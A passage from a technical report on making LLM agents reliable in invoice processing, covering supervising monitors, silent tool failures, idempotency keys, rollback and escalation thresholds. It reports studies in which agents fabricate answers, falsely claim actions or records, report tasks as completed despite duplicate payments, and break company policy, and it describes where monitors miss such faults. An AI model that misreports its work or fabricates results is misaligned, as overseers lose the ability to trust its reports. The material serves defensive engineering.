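Kaynar and colleagues also tried adding a second language model to supervise the agent. At first they simply asked it whether the final answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 hit wrong answers and 39 hit correct ones, because the supervisor had no better way than the agent to know the truth. They therefore moved as much of the checking as possible into ordinary code. The improved monitor works as follows:

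1. Once an error has appeared, the monitor reviews the run after every step. Code counts repeated calls and consecutive errors, and the supervising model can send the agent a correction, up to five times per run.
2. When the agent submits its final answer, code picks out the main values in it. If there are none to check, the agent has to restate its result.
3. If the answer is a sum, an average or a count, code recalculates it from the rows that the agent retrieved and rejects an answer that differs.
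4. For other answers, code searches the tool results for the main values and rejects the answer if none of them appears there.
5. The supervising model then checks only whether the agent has answered the question it was asked.

A rejected answer goes back to the agent with an explanation, and the agent can revise it once. A mistaken rejection therefore doesn't necessarily ruin a correct answer.

With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Without the model's check in step 5, fabrication fell only to 13.4%. The supervisor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, made about six calls per run and was a stronger model than any of the agents, so some of the improvement may come from better advice during the task. A department that already uses the strongest model it can afford should expect a smaller improvement. For Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the two best agents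 in the test, the monitor reduced fabrication by 6.9 points but also reduced correct answers by 5.7 points.

The monitor was least effective against partial data, the most dangerous fault, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In more than two-thirds of these runs the monitor never acted, because no error had appeared. The $32,000 total would also pass the recalculation in step 3, since the rows the agent received do add up to that amount. To catch the incomplete total, the monitor would need a figure from outside the result, such as the number of rows in the file.

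### Whether stronger models do better

Most of these experiments used small or older models, so their exact rates are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. Newer models still have the problem, though. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when all the tools worked, but only about 6% when tools failed silently and it had no warning. Among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size went with an 18-point gain in ordinary task success but only a 5-point gain in recovery from faults.

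In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The agents had to find how many of a catalogue's 400 records met two or three conditions. In the faulty runs, the catalogue ignored or misapplied a condition, then returned a wrong count with a success code. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong count in 89.4% of these runs, though it answered 98.6% of the fault-free tasks correctly. The other two versions, Terra and Luna, were wrong in 62.3% and 59% of the faulty runs, and seven open-weight models were wrong in 74% on average.

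The test is harsh, because the catalogue showed the agent no records and repeated the same wrong count each time. But real databases have similar faults. The researchers sent queries with plausible mistakes to 15 public research databases, and 11 failed silently at least once. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for all records, in one case 691 times too high. When the researchers requested more records per page than the system allowed, 6 of the 14 databases they could test returned a shorter list without an error. A search for duplicate invoices would have the same fault if it stopped at the 100th invoice without an error.

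Dip and colleagues catch many of these faults with simple arithmetic. Suppose a supplier has sent 240 invoices, of which 30 are unpaid. The harness, which is the software that runs the agent's tool calls, requests counts of the unpaid invoices, the invoices that are not unpaid, and all invoices. If the system works, it returns 30, 210 and 240, and the first two add up to the third. If it ignores the payment filter, it returns 240 all three times. Since 240 plus 240 is not 240, at least one count must be wrong.

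Withholding a count that had failed a check prevented far more errors than warning the agent about it. With a warning, the seven open-weight models were still wrong in 70.1% of the faulty runs. GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong in only 11.3%, but Luna was wrong in 63.2%. A prompt that also allowed the answer "cannot be determined" reduced the open-weight models' error rate to 18.2%, with large differences between models. When the harness withheld the suspect count and accepted only counts that had passed, the rate fell to 1.7% for the open-weight models and to between 0 and 1.4% for the GPT-5.6 models.

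The kind of check matters. A related method, described in *Outcome Monitors* (2026), learns what normal results look like and attaches a warning to unusual ones. According to Woo and colleagues, it raised success on Zhu and colleagues' tasks from 10.9% to 28.1%. But in the catalogue test it left 72.2% of answers wrong, because a count that ignores one filter looks normal.

Withholding a result often leaves the agent without an answer. In the main test, the open-weight models ended 95.8% of faulty runs without a count. This is acceptable for a duplicate check, since a clerk can look at the invoice before the company pays. The method also misses faults that leave the arithmetic intact. On six new types of fault, the harness on its own let through wrong counts in 24.5% of cases.

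A simple check that rejects any field name missing from the database's published list is worth adding to any department's tools. When the documentation for nine real databases contained one wrong filter name, agents were wrong in 89.8% of runs without this check and 21% with it.

These results come from the method's developers, who ran the GPT-5.6 tests on the internal platform of Genentech, a biotechnology company, and did not release the logs. The three strongest models also all came from one company. Claude Opus 5.5 was used only to grade answers in Kaynar and colleagues' study, so this group of studies doesn't show how it behaves under such faults.

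### When the tools work and the rule is wrong

An agent can also go wrong when every tool works and every record is accurate. In *TRACE*, for example, the agent handling the consulting invoice followed an outdated approval limit. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) includes a similar test, in which a supervisor asks the agent to register a payment of 86,400, due the next day, and to approve it if it is within the supervisor's limit. The first policy file gives a limit of 100,000 but also refers to later changes. A notice that took effect four days earlier has cut the limit to 50,000. The agent should register the payment, leave it unapproved and refer it to the finance manager.

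None of the checks on tool results would catch an agent that mistakenly applied the old limit. The invoice amount and the old limit are both in the company's files, and 86,400 is less than 100,000.

Sometimes an agent can't see the information it needs to choose correctly. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes actions that look reasonable and follow the user's request but break company policy because of this gap. The missing fact may be in a permissions database or in the history of earlier dealings. For example, an agent processing invoices might see a normal supplier record while the legal department has a payment freeze on file elsewhere.

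In other cases the agent has access to the rule and breaks it anyway. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports on simulated customer service in which software blocked any tool call that violated a formal version of the policy. The software blocked at least one call in 68 of 600 airline trials (11%) and in 131 of 1,368 retail trials (10%). In the largest group, 85 calls, the agent had skipped a required lookup or had not got the customer's confirmation. Another 71 calls involved a booking or order that did not qualify for the operation, or an unconfirmed reason for cancelling. About four-fifths of the trials with a blocked call still succeeded, so these agents could often correct themselves after a block.

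These counts include only violations that a program can recognise. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) covers a wider range, including false statements and promises that no record supports. Its 41 tasks are requests that an employee might make, and each contains something that could lead the agent into a violation. Of 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 918 (40%) contained a violation. This is not the rate to expect in daily work, because every task contained a trap. The most common violation was a false claim about an action or a record, which occurred in 290 runs, so a department can't take the agent's own account of what it has done as proof.

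Strong models make these mistakes too. *Just A Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (2026), which tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among others, records a legal task in which the answer used a limitation period of two years instead of three. It also reports that GPT-5.5 tends to complete a plausible document before checking the hard constraints. An accounts payable agent with this tendency might code an invoice neatly but name the wrong approver.

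Other errors come from unclear rules. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a very small test in which a language model checked 11 loan applications against a lender's policy and correctly flagged 11 of 13 known exceptions. In one of the two misses, the model recognised the exception but marked the rule as met because the application already mentioned the exception. The lender could prevent this error by stating whether a disclosed exception still counts as one. In the other miss, the model overlooked missing covenants, which are conditions that a borrower agrees to keep. It also found exceptions that people had not flagged, such as missing collateral.

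Clearer wording would not have helped with the supervisor's limit, because the current rule was already clear but sat in a separate notice. The simplest remedy is for the company to give the agent a tool that takes the approver's role and today's date and returns the limit in force, so the agent doesn't have to work it out from a policy file and a folder of change notices. On the day of the request, this tool would return 50,000, and ordinary code could compare that with the 86,400 payment.

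## Making actions safe to repeat and to undo

Repeating a failed lookup does little harm, but repeating a payment can lose money. Suppose the invented department's agent asks the bank to pay $9,000 for the monitors, and the request times out after 30 seconds. The request may never have arrived, or the bank may have paid and its reply got lost. The agent can't tell which from the timeout. If it retries, it may pay twice, and if it gives up, the supplier may never get the money. If 0.5% of the department's 10,000 monthly payments timed out after the bank had paid, an agent that always retried would pay 50 invoices twice a month.

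### Four failures with an unclear result

A tool call is atomic if it takes effect either completely or not at all, and the reply shows which. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe four ways in which business software falls short of this:

- In a timeout after dispatch, the other system receives the request and may carry it out, but no reply reaches the agent.
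- With delayed visibility, the action works, but a search straight afterwards reads an older copy of the data and finds nothing.
- In a partial success, only some of the changes take effect. For example, the accounting system creates the invoice record but leaves the amount empty, and it may still return a success code.
- In a stale conflict, someone changes a record after the agent has read it. A clerk might put the invoice on hold just before the agent tries to post it, so the posting fails.

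### Checking before retrying

Mansoor and colleagues put a wrapper, a layer of ordinary code, between the agent and its tools. It checks whether an action has already worked before it repeats the action:

1. For each action, a developer writes a postcondition, which is a checkable statement of what must be true in the records after the action has worked. For the monitors, it would be "there is exactly one payment to this supplier for this invoice number, and it is for $9,000".
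2. The wrapper sends the request with an idempotency key. A system that supports these keys carries out the request only once and answers any repeat with the original result.
3. If the reply is a clear success or failure, the wrapper passes it on. If the outcome is unclear, it waits and then reads the records to check the postcondition. Reading changes nothing, so it can do this as often as it likes.
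4. The check returns true, false or unknown. If it is true, the wrapper reports success. If it is unknown, perhaps because the search index is out of date, the wrapper waits and checks again. Only if it is false does the wrapper repeat the request, with the same key.
5. After a fixed number of retries, the wrapper stops. The experiment allowed one.

The researchers tested this in 300 simulated runs, 25 for each combination of task, fault level and method. One task was to activate a customer and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. At the highest fault level, the probability of a timeout was 35%.

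| Task | Faults | Runs with duplicates, immediate retry | Runs with duplicates, wrapper | Success, immediate retry | Success, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate a customer | Low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Activate a customer | Medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Activate a customer | High | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Record an invoice | Low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Record an invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
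| Record an invoice | High | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

A department that looked only at success rates would miss most of the duplicated actions. With many faults and no wrapper, the agent left the invoice records in the right final state in 96% of runs, but it duplicated an action in 76%. On the customer task, every run with the wrapper succeeded, yet a fifth of them contained duplicates. One likely reason is that the printed postcondition checks the customer's status and activation date but does not count the welcome messages.

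The comparison also overstates the wrapper's benefit, because the agent without it was told to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. Both agents used the same small model, Gemini Flash-Lite. Mansoor and colleagues' figures show a significant drop in duplicates in only four of the six settings, although they write that the drop was significant in all of them. Retrying can repair a real failure, but it also gives the tools another chance to fail. In a separate test on the customer task, a version that checked but never retried did slightly better than the full wrapper, with 80% success against 72% and duplicates in 20% of runs against 28%.

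### Two weak points in the published design

The wrapper computes its key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the details of the request and a time bucket, the fixed interval of clock time in which the request falls. If the buckets were ten minutes long, a payment sent at 10:09:50 and repeated at 10:10:20 would get two different keys, and the bank would treat them as two payments. One in 20 retries sent after 30 seconds would fall into a new bucket and be treated this way.

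The printed procedure avoids this within a single wrapped call, because it receives the key once and uses it for every attempt. But if the program restarts, or the agent gets a failure message and issues the payment again, the wrapper may compute a new key. The key also changes if a second agent takes over the invoice. A safer design computes the key without the time or the agent's identity, and saves it with the invoice before the first attempt.

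The procedure's other weakness is that it can report failure without knowing whether the payment went through. With one retry allowed, it sends the payment, gets a timeout, finds no payment in the records and sends the request again. The loop then ends, and the procedure returns "failure" without reading the second reply or checking the records again. If more retries are allowed, the same problem occurs on the last one. The procedure also returns "failure" when the final check gives an unknown result. The experiment may have used different code, but anyone who copies the printed version will copy these errors.

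In accounts payable, if a payment goes through but is reported as a failure, the agent may pay again. The wrapper should therefore check the records after the last attempt too, and return "done", "not done" or "unknown". An unknown result should block any further payment of that invoice until a person has found out what happened.

### When the first request is still on its way

Checking the records before retrying a payment works only if the first request has finished. If that request is still queued at the bank, the agent may find no payment after a minute and pay again, and the original payment may go through half a minute later.

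Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often agents duplicate actions in 25,930 runs with nine recent models. The agents charged customers, sent e-mails and created tickets in six simulated services, and were told to do everything exactly once. When an action had worked and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. When the request timed out but was still on its way, taking effect 90 seconds after it was sent, the same models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 25% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 68%.

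Li also proves that checking alone cannot solve this. After a timeout, the request may have been lost, or it may be delayed and take effect later. Until a delayed request takes effect, every check gives the same result as if it had been lost. An agent that eventually retries a lost request will therefore also retry a delayed one, and if the original request takes effect after that, there will be two payments.

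Waiting helps if the company knows the longest time a request can take. With the fixed delay of 90 seconds, a wrapper that waited two minutes before checking completed each action exactly once in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour achieved this in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. With idempotency keys available for every action, the agents achieved it in 92% of runs and took less than a minute.

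Across all the faults Li tested, making keys available everywhere reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 28% to 4%. The agents used keys in 98% of runs without special instructions. When agents retried late requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. Most of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key did cause one, as did both retries where the agent made up a new key, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one. Ordinary code should therefore create the key and replace any that the model supplies.

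Other precautions did little or made things worse. A wrapper like the one by Mansoor and colleagues changed the share of runs in which the action happened exactly once by no more than three percentage points for any of four models, mainly because the stronger models already did their own checks. Some software libraries retry failed requests automatically, before the agent sees an error. Simulating these retries reduced the share of exactly-once runs from 72% to 50%, so a company should turn them off for any action without a key.

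An unreliable check can also be worse than no check. Agents duplicated about 30% of the actions that they could look up afterwards but that had no key or other protection against repetition. They duplicated 13% of the actions they could not look up, because they usually asked the human operator. A lookup tool should therefore return "unknown" instead of "not found" if the record might be too new to appear.

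The agents' own reports would not have revealed the duplicates. In the main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 runs with a duplicate. So a company still has to look for double payments when it reconciles its books with the bank.

Li simulated the services, and the duplicate rates depend on the delays chosen for the test. A bigger practical problem is that many systems do not accept keys. In the standard version of the test, only 2 of the 11 kinds of action that needed a key accepted one, and Li suspects that many real systems do worse. Before connecting an agent to its bank or accounting software, a company should find out which actions accept keys. If any of the other actions returns an unclear result, the company should send it to a person.

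### How long a key protects

Keys also expire. Stripe, the payments company, may delete a key after 24 hours, and its *Idempotent requests* warns that reusing a deleted key starts a new request. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers to retry an unanswered request with the same key and details for up to 24 hours. If the outcome is still unknown, they should stop retrying, look up the payment and, if necessary, contact Stripe. While a key is valid, Stripe rejects a repeat with different details, so an agent cannot accidentally change the amount on a retry.

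Other companies keep keys for different periods. Lead Bank accepts a key for 48 hours, after which a customer can use it for another request. The billing company Chargebee recognises repeats for only 30 minutes, according to its *Idempotent requests*. If a payment times out at 5 p.m. on Friday and a clerk approves a retry at 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours have passed. Neither Lead Bank's key nor Chargebee's would prevent a second payment, and Stripe's might not either. The agent needs to store the expiry time with the key and refuse a retry after it.

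*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general rule. The software it describes allows a step only if the step is safe in every situation the evidence has not ruled out. Once a key has expired, the software blocks a retry if there is even a small chance that the first payment worked. In 58 paired trials with two language models, the software applied this rule whether or not it also recommended the next step. The models safely completed 30 tasks with the recommendation and 9 with only the evidence.

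A department does not need elaborate planning software to apply the rule. In a separate test without language models, a planner that looked several steps ahead completed 28 of 37 tasks, and so did three simpler methods. However, the software had an advance list of every possible fault and delay, which a real department would not have.

### Undoing an invoice step by step

An idempotency key prevents a repeated request from making a second payment, but it doesn't help if the first payment was a mistake. A single database can cancel a group of changes together before making them final, but an invoice passes through the accounting software, the bank and the e-mail system, and no single command can undo the changes in all three.

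In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed a method for long database jobs called a saga. It splits the job into steps that are each complete in themselves and pairs every step with a compensating action, which cancels its business effect. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, starting with the latest. For the monitor invoice, they might look like this:

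| Step | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Post the $9,000 invoice | Post a credit note or reversing entry for $9,000 | Both entries stay in the books |
| Pay $9,000 | Before the bank sends it, cancel it; afterwards, ask for a refund | After sending, the supplier holds the money until it returns it |
| E-mail the supplier a payment notice | Send a correction | The supplier has already received the first message |

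Suppose the company discovers that it has already paid for the monitors under another invoice number. If the bank has not yet sent the second payment, the agent cancels it, confirms the cancellation and then reverses the posting. If it reversed the posting first, the payment could still go out with no posted invoice to match it. If the bank has already sent the payment, the agent can only request a refund and record a $9,000 credit note, so that the books show what the supplier owes.

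In *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) proposed compensation for transactions that looked correct to the system at the time but later turned out to be mistaken for reasons outside the system.

Reversing every completed step can be a mistake. If the payment fails because the supplier has closed its bank account, the company still owes $9,000, and reversing the posting would remove that debt from the books. The repair field in the exception catalogue should therefore specify which steps to reverse in each case.

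A compensating action can also time out. If the agent then repeats it without checking whether the first attempt succeeded, the supplier's account may show two credit notes for the same invoice. Each compensating action therefore needs its own postcondition and idempotency key.

Researchers disagree about who should choose the compensating action. According to *POLAR* (2026), the SagaLLM system has a language model write the compensating actions when it builds the workflow. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), which presents a competing system, objects that the model may invent the wrong action or the wrong inputs for it. The objection is convincing for payments, because the compensating actions are few and known in advance. The accounts team can choose them once and have a developer link each one to its tool.

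### Delaying what cannot be undone

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions by whether software can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group. Software can also delay actions in that group until everything else has worked.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that carries out reversible actions, such as database changes, immediately. It holds e-mails and transfers in a queue and tells the agent they are waiting. If the whole job succeeds, the system releases them. If the job fails, it discards them and compensates for the reversible actions in reverse order. The monitor payment would go out only after the matching, coding and posting had all succeeded.

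The researchers tested Atomix with GPT-4.1 on 30 retail customer-service tasks, with a 30% chance of a fault in each tool call. It completed 57% of the tasks without leaving duplicates or half-finished changes, while six other methods completed 0 to 7%. Restoring a saved checkpoint and trying again did almost as well, at 53%, but a checkpoint restores only the agent's own state and cannot recall an e-mail. In a separate test with messages that could not be recalled once sent, Atomix blocked all 500 that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should have.

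That result depends on someone correctly labelling the messages as irreversible. Atomix is also a prototype that runs as a single program, and its developers do not claim it always prevents duplicates after a crash.

*Cordon* (2026) similarly holds back an agent's outside effects and releases them together only after checking the agent's authority and the origin of its data. In *Agentic Transaction* (2026), an agent's work becomes final only if it meets the task's conditions; otherwise, the system rolls it back or compensates for it. Such safeguards are still rare; *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

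### Resuming after a crash or a long wait

An invoice may take days to process, and the server may restart in the meantime. Durable execution saves the result of each finished step so that the program can resume after the last one. If the server crashes after posting the invoice, the restarted program finds the posting in its log and goes on to the payment.

A program that resumes from a log after a crash can repeat an outside action it hadn't yet recorded. If the bank makes a payment but the server crashes before saving the result, the restarted program will pay again. *Agent libOS* (2026) points out that a formal proof for Durable Functions, a Microsoft system that works this way, leaves out calls to outside systems because repeated attempts can cause duplicates.

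The harness should therefore save the exact request and its idempotency key before sending the request, and save the result afterward. If it restarts and finds a request without a result, it can check the postcondition and retry with the saved key while the key is still valid. It should also save the model's decisions, because a model that starts over may choose different steps that no longer match the log.

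Waiting for approval causes a similar problem. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a business system that saves the tool, the values and the affected records when it asks for approval. The agent can work on something else while it waits. Once a person approves, the system carries out the saved request, so the model cannot rewrite the payment.

The saved request may still be out of date. While it waited, the supplier may have sent a credit note, or a clerk may have paid the invoice by hand. The harness should repeat its checks just before it acts, but something could still change between the check and the action. A conditional update closes this gap, because the system that holds the record makes the change only if the record is still in the expected state. One of the services in Li's test updates tickets this way. An accounting system could release a payment only if the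 invoice is still approved and unpaid, which would also prevent the damage from a stale conflict.

Permission may also lapse during the wait. Zhu, Chen and colleagues distinguish systems that check authority when they accept a request from those that check when it takes effect. If a manager's authority ends while a payment is in the bank's queue, only the later check will stop the payment.

### Tools that preview and verify

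Most business software expects an exact record number and makes the change as soon as a request arrives. Pan and Hou divide the process into six operations, though a tool need not offer all of them. For the monitor payment, they would work like this:

1. Search accepts a description, such as "the monitor invoice from last week", and returns possible matches.
2. Resolve picks the right invoice or asks the agent to choose between candidates.
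3. Preview shows what would change, such as the amount, the receiving account and the invoice's new status.
4. Execute makes the payment with an idempotency key.
5. Verify reads the records again and compares them with what the agent intended.
6. Recover returns the cause of any failure and suggests what to do next.

On 50 tasks in a system for managing maintenance and other work in shops, these tools raised the success rate of an agent using MiniMax-M2.7 from 64% to 88%. The number of tasks that needed human help fell from 11 to 3, while the average response time rose from 3.1 to 4.6 seconds. The experiment changed everything at once, so it does not show how much previewing and verifying contributed. Better searching probably accounts for much of the gain, since errors from made-up record numbers fell from 14 to 2. Even in this system, 40 of the 85 tools can change something, but only 25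 offer a preview and 13 verify the result.

The system builds each idempotency key from selected fields of the request and, by default, returns the first result to any matching request for 24 hours. If a payment tool's key used only the supplier and the amount, a second $9,000 invoice from the same supplier on the same day would receive the first one's result, and the agent would wrongly record it as paid. If the key included a free-text description, the system would treat a retry with slightly different wording as a new payment. Using the supplier number and invoice number avoids both problems, though the key also needs an instalment number if the company pays in parts.

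## Deciding when the agent must stop and ask

An agent should hand a case to a person when it can't tell whether a payment went through or when it meets an exception that isn't in the catalogue. The decision is harder for the many invoices where the agent's answer is probably right. If it escalates too few of them, wrong payments go out, but if it escalates too many, the clerks end up checking every line again.

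### Rules, record checks and confidence

The simplest trigger for an escalation is a fixed rule. Ordinary code stops the agent if, say, an invoice is over $25,000, comes from a supplier the company has never paid, or has no order number. Such a rule works even if the agent notices nothing wrong, but it misses risks that nobody foresaw and stops many correct invoices.

A record check compares the agent's result with the company's data. Code can test whether the invoice lines add up to the total, or whether the payment exceeds the value of the goods received. This catches errors in small, ordinary invoices that no fixed rule would stop. It fails when the data are incomplete, which is why Kaynar and colleagues' monitor missed most totals with missing rows.

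The company can also ask the agent how likely it is to be right and escalate when the answer falls below a cut-off. This method needs no rule or matching record, so it could cover cases such as an ambiguous e-mail from a supplier. It works only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong than when it is right.

Oracle, in a guide to building agents with its software, recommends checking for a risk right after the step that introduces it. A supplier search, for example, may return no match, several matches, or a record that the user isn't allowed to see. The agent should ask the requester to choose if there are several matches, and end the run if access is denied. If a service fails, the agent should notify an administrator, because an accounts clerk can't renew an expired login.

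### A minimum level set by code

In *Governed Agentic Process Automation*, Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti (2026) tested whether language models request the approvals that a company's policy requires. They used 166 realistic but invented records of new employees, supplied by a contact-centre company. For each person, the model chose a level of control: standard, enhanced or human approval. The policy required human approval for the 43 people who had high data access and were managers or contractors.

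Qwen2.5, a small model, chose "enhanced" for all 43. This was stricter than the standard controls, but the model never requested the required approval. Its decisions on whether to involve a person were still right 74% of the time, because the other 123 employees didn't need approval. A department that looked only at overall accuracy would not have noticed that the agent missed every case that needed approval. Llama 3.1, a model of similar size, requested approval for all 43 but also for 10 employees who didn't need it.

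The experiment shows that a model's general sense of risk is no substitute for the company's own limit. It doesn't show that models ignore rules they are given, because the prompt did not contain the policy. Larger models might come closer to the limit, but their answers would still be guesses.

The remedy is a floor, a minimum level that code works out from the fields in the record. The final decision is the stricter of the model's choice and the floor:

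final level = max(model's choice, floor)

The policy sets a minimum level of review, which the model can raise but not lower. If the model chooses "enhanced" but the policy requires "human approval", the case goes to a person. When several rules apply, the strictest sets the minimum. If the model returns an invalid answer, code applies the policy directly. For the $45,000 consulting invoice in *TRACE*, the minimum would have been a review by procurement, however well the amounts matched.

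With the floor in place, both models sent all 43 cases to a person. The same policy supplied both the floor and the correct answers, so this result follows from the design and isn't evidence of the models' judgement. The floor can't reduce unnecessary requests, and Llama 3.1 still made eight. It also doesn't help if someone has entered the wrong access level in the employee's record.

### Calibration and discrimination

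Fixed rules and floors leave many cases to the agent, so it matters whether its confidence predicts success. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) distinguish two properties of confidence in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the actual success rate. A well-calibrated agent is right in 90% of the cases where it claims to be 90% sure. Discrimination is how well the confidence separates successes from failures. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

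An agent's confidence scores can be well calibrated without separating correct invoices from wrong ones, and they can separate them without being well calibrated. The invented department's agent processes 98% of its 10,000 invoices correctly. If it reported 98% confidence for every invoice, it would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use the scores to find the 200 errors. If it reported 60% for every correct invoice and 50% for every wrong one, it would be badly calibrated, but a cut-off of 55% would catch every error.

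The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the sum, while a right one adds 0.01.

Discrimination matters more than calibration for choosing which cases to escalate. A company can correct poor calibration by comparing the agent's past confidence scores with its actual results and rescaling the scores. Rescaling keeps the cases in the same order, so it can't fix poor discrimination.

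### How well agents recognise their own errors

Agents have been badly overconfident in coding tests. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success either before work began or after reading the finished code.

| Model | Predicted success, after | Actual success | AUROC, before | AUROC, after |
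|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The estimates made after reading the code were hardly better than chance. They also tended to be worse than those made beforehand, though with only 100 tasks this difference could be accidental. Asking the second agent to look for bugs rather than judge whether the code was correct reduced the share of failures it rated at 70% or higher from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this only lowered all the estimates by about the same amount. Ordinary rescaling improved calibration more.

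*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found a similar pattern in shorter coding tasks. Every model overestimated how likely it was to succeed, although most could tell easy tasks from hard ones better than chance.

Results are much better for research questions. In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), five open-weight models searched the web for answers and reported their confidence at every step. The average AUROC was 0.85 at the end of a run but no higher than 0.60 halfway through, because agents often switched to a new line of search, and their confidence in the old one was a poor guide to whether the final answer would be right. An invoice agent should therefore report its confidence after preparing the posting, just before carrying it out.

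These results may differ from the coding results because the tasks differ. An agent that has found a name can check it against every clue in the question, but code that looks right can still fail a test the agent has never seen. Invoice exceptions probably include both answers the agent can check and answers it can't, so a department would have to measure how well the agent tells its right answers from its wrong ones on the department's own work.

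Newer models have improved unevenly. Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Calibration clearly improved. Discrimination generally improved in simulated customer service, which is closer to back-office work than general research is, but that result rests on only 26 tasks. Discrimination did not improve overall in general research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

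The number of steps an agent has taken may predict failure as well as its stated confidence does. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, found that confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent to predict whether it would succeed at simulated household tasks, text games and online shopping. Training raised the AUROC of its predictions from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. But a baseline using only step number and output length reached 0.79–0.86, and beat the trained confidence in two of the three settings. An unusually long run is therefore worth treating as a warning, and the harness can easily count steps.

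Companies that run their own models can also use the model's internal activity to predict whether an agent will succeed. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026), methods that did this made the best predictions in all nine combinations of model and task. The probabilities the model assigned to its own words were the weakest signal.

A model's confidence, even when imperfect, can help decide which cases to review first. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) describes a model that identified patients' courses of treatment from their medical records. Clinicians who reviewed cases in random order had to check 82% of them before the error rate among the rest fell to 5%. Starting with the model's least confident cases reduced that share to 62%, and a method based on calibrated evidence reduced it to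 45%. A finance department could likewise use low confidence to add cases to the review queue, but it should not let high confidence override a fixed rule or a failed record check.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the agent's result is wrong, L the loss if the error goes through, d the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and c the cost of a review. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the company pays c and still expects to lose p × (1 − d) × L through errors the reviewer misses. The review therefore saves p × d × L and costs c, so it is worthwhile when

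p × d × L > c, or equivalently p > c / (d × L).

With the invented department's $2 reviews, 60% catch rate and $400 average loss, the threshold is 2 / (0.6 × 400), or about 0.83%.

| | Ordinary invoices | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error | 0.5% | 10.5% |
| Expected saving per review | $1.20 | $25.20 |
| Cost per review | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Monthly result of reviewing them all | $6,800 loss | $34,800 gain |

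The department should review the exceptions and let the ordinary invoices through, unless a rule or record check stops them. If it had applied the formula to the overall error rate of 2%, it would have reviewed everything and gained only $28,000.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a threshold of c / L, which leaves out the catch rate. That makes sense in the paper's experiments, which define the person's decision as correct. In the invented department, the threshold would be 0.5%, exactly the error rate of ordinary invoices, so 8,500 reviews a month would seem to break even when they lose money. A real reviewer may also catch fewer than 60% of errors.

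A different formula applies when the person handles the case from scratch instead of checking the agent's work. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes this for a junior agent that can pass a task to a more reliable senior one. At the end of the task, the junior should hand over if p > (1 − q) + c / L, where p is the chance that the junior is wrong, q is the chance that the senior is right, c is the cost of handing over and L is the loss from an error. Suppose a clerk needs ten minutes for an invoice, at a cost of $10, and gets 2% wrong. With a loss of $400 per error, the threshold is 2% + 10 / 400, or 4.5%. The agent's error rate on the exceptions is still above that.

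Thresholds for human review vary widely between businesses. For content moderation, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) assumes that a review costs about 64% as much as a missed error. At that ratio, even a perfect review would be worth its cost only if the model had more than about a 64% chance of being wrong.

### Rare but very large losses

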